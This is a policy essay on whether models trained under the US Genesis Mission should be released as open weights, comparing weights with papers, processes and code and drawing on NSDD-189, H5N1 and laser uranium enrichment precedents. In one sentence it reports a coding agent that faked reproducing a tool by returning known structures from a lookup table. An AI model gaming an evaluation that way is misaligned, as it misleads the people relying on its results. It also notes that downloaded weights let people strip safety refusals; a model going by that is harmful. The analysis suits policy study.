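# Restricting the outputs of publicly funded science: what past cases imply for government-trained AI models

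## Government-trained models and the rule that public science is published

The United States government funds much of the country's basic research and usually lets researchers publish what they find. It has made exceptions, mostly in nuclear physics, the study of dangerous pathogens and cryptography, where officials have at times classified results, asked journals to leave out details or required a licence to send a program abroad. Government laboratories now also train artificial-intelligence models for science, using public supercomputers and data. These models are research results too, though unusual ones, and somebody has to decide whether to publish them as papers are published.

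A laboratory that has just trained such a model holds a large file of numbers, the model's weights. Training consists of adjusting those numbers until the model's predictions fit the data, and the weights, together with the architecture (the plan for combining them), are enough to run the model. The laboratory might publish the file. That is an open-weight release: anyone can download the weights, run the model on suitable hardware and, as Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* explains, alter it by training it further on new data, which practitioners call fine-tuning. (The term "open source", used strictly, asks for more, including the training code and data.)

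Alternatively, the laboratory might keep the file and let outsiders use the model on the laboratory's computers, which is called hosted access. Argonne National Laboratory already runs such a service. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's supercomputing facility, describes secure access to a range of language models running on the facility's machines. A laboratory might instead restrict the model to its own staff.

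An organization that hosts a model can turn users away, record what they ask, or switch the model off, but if it publishes the weights, it loses those powers over every downloaded copy. Withholding the weights, however, prevents scientists elsewhere from checking or building on a model that the public paid for. American companies disagree about how open models should be. Mint reports that the chipmaker Nvidia signed an open letter in July 2026 asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has supported open models in general but pointed to their possible misuse for cyber or biological attacks. A public laboratory has to decide the same question under rules that officials wrote for papers, processes and programs.

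### The Genesis Mission order

Executive Order 14363, which President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, commits the government to producing scientific models across many fields (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order creates the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up research with AI, and puts the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. DOE's 17 national laboratories include those that design nuclear weapons. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, which fits a little awkwardly with releasing the models because the Manhattan Project was secret.

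The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which the Secretary of Energy must set up and operate. The platform is to combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI agents that explore designs and automate laboratory work, simulation tools, datasets, and "domain-specific foundation models". A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Some of the training data will come from federal scientific datasets, which the order calls the largest such collection in the world. The platform will also hold proprietary data, whose owners may want to limit how models trained on it are shared.

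The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges spanning six priority domains, which include biotechnology, nuclear fission and fusion, critical materials and semiconductors. A model trained on genomes or proteins therefore falls well within the programme, as does a model for reactor physics. The government has restricted research results in both fields before.

Several clauses deal with security. The platform must meet the applicable rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. For outside partners, section 5 of the order gives the Secretary a longer list of duties:

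- to draw up standard partnership frameworks, including data-use and model-sharing agreements;
- to set policies on who owns, licenses and commercialises intellectual property from the mission;
- to impose "uniform and stringent" access and cybersecurity standards on non-federal collaborators who use the datasets, models and computers, with compliance with classification, privacy and export-control requirements;
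- to establish procedures for vetting and authorising users.

Nearly all of these provisions govern access to the platform. A university group that wants to use it must pass vetting and obey export law. The order does not specify whether a laboratory may post a finished model on the internet, and it never mentions weights. The export-control clause requires collaborators to follow existing law, which leaves open whether that law covers weights. The intellectual property provision comes closest to a release rule, since a licensing policy could favour open or closed licences, but the order leaves that choice to the Secretary. The model-sharing agreements suggest that the drafters expected models to pass between known parties on agreed terms. That fits hosted access or a controlled transfer better than a public download, though it does not rule out the latter.

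### What the Department of Energy has done since

The Department of Energy (2026) publicly supported openness on 7 August 2026, when it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a programme to produce open-weight foundation models for science. The announcement cites open science, reproducibility and "responsible AI", and names biology among the fields the models should serve, alongside materials, energy systems, earth-system modelling, fusion and high-energy physics.

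The first model in the series is Genesis-Science-1, which DOE is developing with Arcee AI, a small American company that builds open-weight models. The two announced it on 23 July. According to Arcee AI (2026), the company will secure the computing power, curate the data, and train and release the model, while scientists at the national laboratories supply material, define research tasks and judge the results. The release is to include the weights, a technical report and public examples of the training environments. The initial areas of work, which do not include biology, are fairly low-risk: modernising old scientific code, analysing experiments, running simulation campaigns, materials science and energy systems.

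DOE's safeguards for this model apply mainly to its inputs. Laboratory material enters the programme only after passing the release review that DOE already requires before its laboratories' work is made public. Outside contributions must pass five further gates, listed on DOE's contributor portal as scientific fit, rights and handling, expert and evaluation readiness, technical integration, and final selection. Beyond a general reference to evaluation, neither announcement describes a separate test that the finished weights must pass before Arcee publishes them. Checking the inputs is enough to show that the model is fit for release only if the model can do nothing hazardous that its individual sources could not, an assumption disputed by people worried about biological models.

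The Department of Energy (DOE) justifies open weights mostly by the needs of institutions. A laboratory may want to run a model inside its own network, keep one version unchanged for years so that others can repeat its results, adapt the model to a specialised field, and avoid permanent dependence on a company's service. These are good reasons, and hosted access meets them badly. DOE's *About Genesis-Science-1* adds that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, audit logs and other controls, and that "the institution responsible for the work" must design and enforce them. That holds for a national laboratory that downloads the model, but it gives no protection against a careless or hostile downloader who answers to no such institution. Most of the stated needs could also be met by giving the weights to vetted institutions under an agreement of the kind the order already provides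 for, so the case for a fully public download has to rest on the wider benefits to science and industry.

Genesis-Science-1 is also limited evidence about models that DOE trains itself, because Arcee is finding the computing power and doing the training. Around the start of September, a newsletter from Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, still described the model as in development, so it is not yet a precedent.

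Elsewhere in the mission, the Department leans towards hosting models. It demonstrated its platform at a summit in July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a Model Access Gateway through which users at partner institutions sign on with a single identity, pick a model and generate a key. A user with a key can query a model without holding its weights. Models from projects that DOE funds under the mission may also be hosted. The funding call, reproduced in Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, provides that successful models "may be integrated into the American Science Cloud", a computing network that will "host and distribute" models and data to researchers, according to AIP (the American Institute of Physics). Distributing a model would be a quite different policy from hosting it, because researchers would receive the weights.

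The number of models at issue could be large. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 8 October, puts the first year's cohort at 297 projects. Most are small first-phase awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and not all will produce a model whose release would be disputed. Unlike with a model built wholly inside a laboratory, the department may not always be the one to decide whether a model is released, because funded teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets rights of use, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) also allows foreign institutions to join a team, though not to lead one, and does not require investigators to be citizens or permanent residents. Any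 later decision to treat a model as controlled technology would therefore have to deal with foreign participants who already have it.

*The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, will concentrate on classified AI development. The programme therefore includes plans for models that anyone can download, a gateway to models that require an access key, and work that stays secret. DOE has not published a general rule for deciding which of these categories a new model belongs in. The department's *models team fact sheet* describes a shared library that experts from all 17 laboratories will build, with tests of each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety, but it does not specify how a poor safety result would affect a model's release.

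Two deadlines in the order have passed, but this remains unclear. The order required the Secretary to seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability on at least one national challenge within 270 days, or by about 21 August 2026. The July demonstration, a month early, was a pre-recorded video of an unfinished platform. It disappointed some of the audience, and FedScoop did not report whether DOE counts it as meeting the order's test. The first annual report to the President was due by 24 November 2026. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* mentions a first-anniversary progress report from Gil's office, which may or may not be the same document. The order does not require the Secretary to publish the annual report. The report's required topics include publications and shared access to computing, but not which models DOE has released or withheld.

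### National Security Decision Directive 189

The order contains no release rule, so a laboratory has to rely on older policy, the most important of which dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology on a large scale, and some officials blamed open science. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers at an optical engineering conference in San Diego, and their authors withdrew more than a hundred of them at short notice. University scientists protested. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was already studying the problem and published *Scientific Communication and National Security* that autumn. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology but found that open scientific communication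 accounted for very little of the damage. It recommended leaving most university research free of controls, classifying the small part that needed secrecy, and applying limited restrictions to a narrow grey area between the two.

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. It went further than the panel by leaving out the grey area. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly within the scientific community. It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental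 research at colleges, universities and laboratories, agencies are to control it through classification. An agency should decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant or contract, and should review its awards periodically. It may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except where a statute provides otherwise.

Classification is attractive here partly because it is burdensome. An official who wants to classify a result needs legal authority, has to assign it a level of secrecy and must then confine it to people with clearances in approved buildings. These requirements discourage overuse. A vaguer label such as "sensitive" would take almost no effort to apply and would leave researchers unsure what they could say. The drafters also wanted researchers to know the terms before they started. A university could then decline secret work,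 as many do, rather than discover halfway through a project that its students could not publish their theses.

There is a good argument that the directive needs an option between classification and open publication. Some results may be too dangerous to publish openly yet useful to thousands of people without clearances. The lack of a middle option later became a serious problem in biological research. Models also complicate the timing of the decision, since a laboratory may not learn what a model can do until it has been trained and tested, long after the award.

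The directive still seems to be in force, as no president is known to have revoked it. In November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the national security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed in a letter that it remained in effect, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in memoranda in 2008 and 2010. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, recommended in *Fundamental Research Security* that the National Science Foundation support the directive's principles and discourage new intermediate categories of control. But the directive is a statement of executive policy, so any president could replace it without Congress, and a researcher would struggle to enforce it in court. Its exception for statutes is also wide, since nuclear secrecy and export control both rest on acts of Congress.

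Even if fully enforced, NSDD-189 would not oblige a laboratory to release a model, because it limits the restrictions that agencies place on research. If an agency ordered a university grantee to withhold the weights from an unclassified project, the university would have a strong argument that the order violated the directive. A national laboratory that chose to host its own model rather than release the weights would be in a different position, similar to that of a scientist who does not publish. It is debatable, however, how far a choice by a laboratory that DOE owns and funds is separate from a restriction by DOE.

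### Is open release the custom?

The directive's definition of fundamental research depends on what researchers *ordinarily* publish. Whether model weights count as a product of such research therefore depends partly on what public bodies have done with them, and many have released them for free.

In August 2025 NASA and IBM released Surya, a model that forecasts solar flares and that anyone can download. They had trained it on about nine years of observations from NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory. The following month two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a general language model trained on the centre's public supercomputer, Alps. They published versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and documentation of the data, which makes the project among the most open of its kind.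 In biology, a team led from Argonne trained a family of models called GenSLMs in 2022 to track new variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. The team trained them on microbial gene sequences and then on genomes of the virus, and made the trained models available for download.

These examples support the claim that open release is a common default, but not that it is universal. The Genesis Open Models Initiative would strengthen the claim if the promised weights appear. Any list of this kind leans towards openness, because released models are easy to find and laboratories have little reason to advertise the ones they keep back. NASA's solar-flare model also poses little danger, so the agency's readiness to publish it is weak evidence about what DOE should do with a capable model of pathogens. GenSLMs is closer to that case, but its developers released it four years ago, when models were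 much weaker and fewer officials were asking whether to release such models.

### Who has been restrained before

Four kinds of restriction could displace that default, and the government has used each of them. It used classification against a private company in 2001, when DOE decided that SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium, contained nuclear secrets even though an Australian firm had developed it with its own money. It applied review before publication to grant-funded universities in 2011, when an advisory board asked two research groups and their journals to leave details out of papers on the H5N1 influenza virus. It used export licensing to restrain individual cryptographers, including Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who sued for the right to publish an encryption program. The fourth is withholding by the owner, which works through the contracts under which companies and universities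 run almost all of DOE's national laboratories.

Each of these parties has a counterpart in the Genesis Mission. Arcee is a private company that will hold the weights it trains. Many of the 297 funded projects have university members, who expect to publish. Individual researchers will fine-tune whatever DOE releases and post the results. To stop any of them from publishing, the government would have to act against someone who may object and who may have a constitutional right to speak. But when a national laboratory trains a model on its own machines, the government or its contractor already holds the weights and can keep them private by doing nothing.

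## How model weights differ from a paper, a process or a program

How well restrictions written for papers, industrial processes and source code (a program in the form that programmers write and read) would work on weights depends on five practical questions. Rough answers for all four objects look like this:

| | Paper | Industrial process | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an official define the controlled thing? | Yes, by text or subject | Partly, since much of it is know-how | Yes, by text or function | The file, yes; what it can do, poorly |
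| Can an expert judge its danger by reading it? | Usually | Usually, given the full design | Often, with effort | No, someone has to run tests |
| Can the owner withhold part of it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly, once training has finished |
| Can anyone recall it after release? | No, but readers still have to reproduce the work | Sometimes, while few people know it | No, and copies keep working | No, and copies keep working |
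| How soon will others have the same? | Depends on how close rival groups are | Often years | Depends on how hard it is to write | Months for general models, unknown for biological ones |

### The example model

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Its details are chosen only to bring the relevant rules into play. A national laboratory and a university partner train a genome model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. One student on the project is a foreign citizen. The model has 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and learns from 2 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers split their data. Some of the data comes from a collection that only approved users may see.

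The finished weights take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. They would fit on a cheap memory stick, and someone with a 100-megabit home connection could download them in under half an hour.

### Defining, judging and dividing a model

A rule that named a specific weights file would be close to useless, even though the laboratory can identify its own file exactly. Anyone who trains the model a little further gets a different file that does much the same things. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two also produces a different file, half the size and usually almost as good. An author can paraphrase a paper too, but a reader will recognise the result.

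A regulator could instead define the controlled model by the amount of computation used to train it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the example model needs 6 × 10 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²³, which is just over the threshold. If the laboratory had stopped at 1.5 trillion tokens, the model would have fallen below the threshold, but there would be little reason to think it safer.

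Definitions based on a model's purpose also have gaps. The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for "general-purpose" models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a large protein model, cites an analysis that found the Act poorly suited to specialist models.

Officials care most about what a model can do, but nobody can determine that by reading its weights. A virologist can read a paper about a virus and form a view of its danger, even if other virologists disagree. To learn what a model can do, someone has to set it tasks and score the results. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on three practical tasks in molecular biology. For comparison, biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks. Every model the team could score, including two open-weight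 models, beat the median expert.

Such results need careful reading because the tasks required participants to write code, which suits language models, whereas a biologist would often use a dedicated design tool. Three of the closed models also refused one task every time, so the team could not measure their ability on it. A genome model is harder still to test this way because it predicts sequences and does not answer questions. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found no framework for biological models comparable to those for language models, and proposed one.

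A low score also proves less than a high one, since better preparation might have raised it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The paper says the results probably underestimate those models slightly, because the testers did not tune their set-up to each one. A laboratory that tests its model before release therefore learns only the minimum that the model can do.

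Withholding part of a model is difficult for a similar reason. An editor can strike a methods section from a paper and a programmer can leave out a module, but a model's knowledge of a topic is spread through its parameters, and there is no known set of them that a laboratory could delete to remove only that topic. Leaving data out before training is more dependable. The developers of the Evo genome models, for example, excluded the sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Proposals to sort pathogen data into tiers of access rest on the same idea. It is still unclear how easily a determined person who downloads a model could fill the gaps this leaves.

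Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the released weights can undo such safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

### Why weights demand less of their user

A paper describes a method, and the reader has to carry it out. In experimental biology, much of what makes a method work is never written down. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, refers to knowledge that researchers pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations. The need for this knowledge has limited what outsiders can do with a published result.

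Someone rebuilding the example model from a paper would face a similar problem. They would have to gather the data, write the training code, guess the settings that the paper left out and pay for the computing. The weights contain the result of that work. Someone who downloads them can get the same predictions as the laboratory using a graphics card with roughly 24 gigabytes of memory, which a hobbyist can afford, and enough skill to install standard software.

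This saves the user the work of building the model. They must still know what to ask of it, and someone must still make the predicted sequence in a laboratory. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the gap between computation and physical laboratory work as a significant constraint. Language models may be narrowing that gap. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which they did better than 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology protocols. But the same update calls the evidence on biological weapons limited and contested, and troubleshooting an experiment on a screen is not the same as doing it.

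### Why nobody can recall a published copy

Like published papers, model weights cannot be recalled. A retraction warns readers but does not remove the copies they already have. Weights are closest to source code in this respect, because each copy keeps working without further help from its author. But when a fault is found in a program, most users install the security update because they want the protection, whereas someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

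AISI says a host's powers over its model are "lost permanently" at release, along with the chance to improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that such terms are hard to enforce. It cites the alleged use of an open-weight Meta model for Chinese military purposes, even though the model's licence prohibited such use.

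The laboratory can therefore host the example model for a year and publish the weights then if it finds no serious problem, but if it publishes now and a problem turns up, it cannot recall them. That favours waiting whenever the danger is uncertain, though waiting hinders other scientists and achieves little if someone else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

### How soon others would have the same model

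The best-known estimate of that interval is for general-purpose models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its analysts took the strongest open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. When they required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag was six months.

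Both figures are probably too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The lag also varies by skill. AISI found in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, and warned against applying the result to other capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October.

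There is some evidence that open and closed general models differ little in biological knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical know-how relevant to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. But this evidence concerns language models that can discuss biology. No one appears to have published a lag in months for specialist biological models such as the example model. Epoch's four-month figure would be a poor substitute because it reflects competition among well-funded companies to build much the same product, whereas a national laboratory's genome model may have no close rival.

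The nearest biological evidence, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), measures the cost and difficulty of rebuilding published tools. Four coding agents (language models that write and run programs) were asked to rebuild selected functions of three tools for designing molecules and proteins. Each attempt had 12 hours on one modest graphics card, no internet access and the original training data. The agents received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool.

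The simplest tool's code and weights are closed, but every agent's version scored on average no more than about 2% below the original, even when the agent was given only the abstract. The best agent also beat the published score of ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein-design tool. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, and one that appeared to do so had returned known structures from a lookup table. The average attempt cost about $13 for the simplest tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

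These results weaken the case for publishing a paper while withholding the weights, at least for small tools. They do not show that agents can copy a tool in every respect, because the team scored each one on a single main measure, and the agents may have memorised some of the public code. The agents also received the data, so they did not have to do one of the hardest parts of the job. The example model is far larger than these tools, and training it would take more than ten thousand times the computation that one of those graphics cards can perform in 12 hours.

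Even so, a serious organisation could afford the computing. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used slightly more computing, 1.6 × 10²³ operations, to train one of the Llama 2 language models it released in July 2023. Assuming a modern AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the example model's final training run would cost around $200,000. Staff and failed runs would raise the total, perhaps to several times that amount.

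Data is more likely to determine how quickly a rival could match the example model. NTI calls data a critical bottleneck and expects gaps in it to widen the divide between open and proprietary models. If public sequences are nearly as good as the controlled collection, a capable rival might succeed fairly quickly. If the model's quality depends on the controlled data, outsiders could take much longer, and withholding the weights would delay them more. Publishing the weights would then also give people some of the benefit of data they were not approved to see.

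### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Whether extra time is worth having depends on who would use the model and for what. The standard account is Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), written after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version that year, partly to show that withholding was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that OpenAI's critics relied on an unreliable comparison with computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

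On the attacker's side, they ask whether he would obtain the knowledge anyway and whether he could apply it. Publication matters most to people in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to produce it. The form of publication changes who those people are. A new scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups, code to less capable ones, and weights to anyone who could not afford to train the model.

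Publication helps defenders only if they can use the knowledge and didn't already have it. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how expensive it is to spread. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Publishing research on making pathogens helps them less, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Publishing research on uranium enrichment helps them least, because knowing how a centrifuge works does almost nothing to protect a city from a bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively place AI nearer the harmful end of this range than computer security, and they stress that their framework leaves out the wider benefits of open science.

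The part of the account about attackers fits the example model well. A large state programme could train its own model, and a person with no knowledge of biology could do little with the output. The people to worry about are trained biologists who have a laboratory but lack the data or money to train a model. It is unknown how many of them would want to cause harm, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* reports that researchers disagree about whether today's biological tools add to real-world risk at all. Coding agents shift both the upper and lower limits of skill in this group. They make it easier to rebuild a tool, so publication matters less to skilled groups, but they also help less skilled people to use one. It is not clear which effect is larger.

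Shevlane and Dafoe's account of how disclosure helps defenders needs adjusting for model weights. They mostly treat disclosure as a warning or a source of ideas for a remedy, but a genome model can itself be a defensive tool. Argonne's GenSLMs, for example, was built to track variants of the Covid-19 virus. However, health agencies and vaccine developers are mostly known institutions, so a laboratory could vet them and give them hosted access. An attacker would have to get through the same vetting. Defenders would therefore still get much of the benefit if the laboratory kept the weights, but not all of it. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient data to an outside computer, for instance, could not run the hosted model on that data.

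There is still disagreement about how to account for other people's models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an approach based on "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Judged this way, one more release may look harmless. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were already fully open source.

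Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of reasoning, and the claim that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every developer accepted it, every developer would publish. They think researchers should decide as they would want the whole field to decide. That is a lot to ask of a single research group, but it suits the Department of Energy, which funds hundreds of projects and whose choice about one model could become the rule for many. The department cannot control foreign developers or withdraw models that people have already downloaded. A reasonable compromise would be to take account of those models but give no weight to future releases that the department could prevent.

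## Classification: the case of laser uranium enrichment

Enriching uranium means raising the share of one isotope, uranium-235, which fuels most power reactors and, when concentrated much further, can fuel a bomb. Compact methods worry arms controllers because a small plant that uses little electricity is easier to hide than a large one.

The United States has kept the details of uranium enrichment secret since the 1940s, under a law much broader than its ordinary secrecy rules. Unlike NSDD-189, which covers only government-funded research, the law also covers research that the government neither funded nor knew about. Officials have applied it to laser enrichment, first at the government's own laboratories and later to a process from a private company in Australia.

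### What the Atomic Energy Act keeps secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Uranium enrichment falls under the second. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

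The definition of Restricted Data applies no matter who produced the information. Under the doctrine known as "born secret", such information is classified from the moment it exists, before any official has seen it. For most other secrets, an executive order lets officials classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from a newsletter that Steven Aftergood wrote for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), illustrates the difference with a private citizen who sketches a weapon design on a napkin. In principle, the government could claim control of the napkin.

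Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Act enforces the doctrine by allowing fines and imprisonment for anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

The Department of Energy's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR part 1045, 2018), make the doctrine less automatic than its name suggests. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether to classify it. The director may do so only if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

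To judge that, the director considers whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group make a weapon, and how its release would affect foreign relations. The director must also consider the benefits of publication, including its value to public discussion and economic growth. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified. Officials may not classify anything to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

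The rules also presume that basic science is unclassified. They presume the same of most civilian power reactor technology, but expressly exclude enrichment technology. For production processes, they presume that general descriptions are unclassified and that details of critical steps or components are classified. A textbook can therefore explain the principle of laser enrichment, but an engineer at an enrichment plant cannot publish the plant's drawings.

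### From a guide to a stamp on a document

Most people who mark documents as secret use a classification guide instead of weighing these criteria themselves. The guide lists topics in detail and gives the status and level of secrecy of each. The people applying it, who may work for contractors, must be trained and may classify documents only in their fields of expertise. When no guide covers a topic, the question goes to the Office of Classification, which has 30 days to find existing guidance that applies. If there is none, the director has 90 days from receiving the document to report a decision. In the meantime, everyone must handle the document as at least Secret, the middle of three levels.

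Under the classification rules, a collection of unclassified facts can become classified if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. People with access to Restricted Data also may not confirm or correct press reports about it, because a comment from someone with access could do more harm than the report itself.

Many other government secrets lose their protection after a set time, but Restricted Data stays classified until an authorised official declassifies it. The department must review its guides at least every five years, and anyone may propose a topic for declassification. The director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to declassify it, using the same criteria, and does so jointly with the Defense Department if the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons. A leak does not by itself declassify information, although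 a credible one can prompt a review. Someone whose request for a classified document is refused can appeal only within the department. The interagency panel that hears appeals about other secrets has no authority over Restricted Data.

Declassification can take decades. In 2008 the Department of Energy declassified figures on how much American centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that now do most of the world's enrichment, had improved during the 1960s. According to Aftergood (2012), in *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department*, it did so partly because of independent research by the scholar R. Scott Kemp, who published the figures in 2009 with the department's approval. Aftergood thought the department's procedure was well designed but noted that the public had rarely, if ever, used its right to propose a topic for declassification.

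### Information the government did not produce

Privately generated information has extra safeguards against classification. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing, and neither can delegate the decision. The department must then announce the classification in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but need not reveal any details. The department adopted these safeguards in 1998, after public-interest groups objected to classifying private work at all.

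The Secretary of Energy's decisions to classify inventions are hard to reconcile with the born-secret doctrine. If the law makes an invention secret from the moment of its creation, the Secretary's signature should not change its status. In practice, an inventor has no official confirmation until the Secretary signs, and until then might reasonably assume that the work is free to publish. The Atomic Energy Act can be read either way, and no court has settled how far it binds someone who has never held a government secret.

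The safeguards are also easier to remove than the power they limit, because they exist only in regulation. In May 2026 the department issued a rule under which part 1045 would have expired on 13 July 2031 unless the department extended it (Department of Energy, *zero based regulating*, 2026). It withdrew the rule on 9 July after critical comments, but an identical proposal is still pending, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (*DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026). If part 1045 lapsed, nobody would gain a right to publish, because the Act's definition of Restricted Data would remain in force, and inventors would lose the requirement of a written decision by the Secretary.

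### The government's own laser programmes

Laser enrichment works because the two main isotopes of uranium absorb slightly different colours of light. A finely tuned laser can therefore act on one and leave the other alone. Two government laboratories began trying to make this an industrial process in the early 1970s. Lawrence Livermore in California worked on uranium vapour, in a programme called atomic vapor laser isotope separation (AVLIS), while Los Alamos in New Mexico worked on a gaseous uranium compound.

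The Department of Energy chose Livermore's method over the Los Alamos one in 1982. In 1985 it also chose Livermore's method over an advanced centrifuge as the eventual replacement for the country's ageing enrichment plants. Livermore developed a military version for purifying weapons plutonium, and the department planned a plant for it in Idaho before dropping the idea around 1990. In the mid-1990s the civilian project passed to USEC, a corporation that the government had set up to run its enrichment business and sold to investors in 1998. USEC stopped the work in 1999 because it did not expect an adequate return. By then the programme had cost around $2 billion and had not produced a commercial plant.

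The laboratories published a good deal. Livermore scientists told a conference in June 1974 that they had separated uranium isotopes with lasers, and Los Alamos scientists described the general approach in their laboratory's magazine in 1982. Much of the underlying research on lasers and on how atoms and molecules absorb light appeared in ordinary journals. Outsiders could also debate the consequences, as the physicist Allan Krass did in *Science* in 1977 when he examined the danger of proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries). The laboratories withheld detailed equipment designs and performance data, and part 1045 now separates classified from unclassified information in roughly the same place.

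This arrangement let scientists build careers on the open part of their work and let the public know what its money was buying. It also revealed to other governments that the idea worked in a laboratory and that the United States thought it worth a great deal of money, which may have helped foreign programmes choose what to try.

### SILEX

Two scientists in Sydney, Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve, invented SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), and their company, Silex Systems, began developing it in 1992. Like the abandoned Los Alamos method, it works on a gaseous compound. In 1996 USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop SILEX for uranium, so for about three years the same corporation was responsible for both Livermore's process and a foreign competitor.

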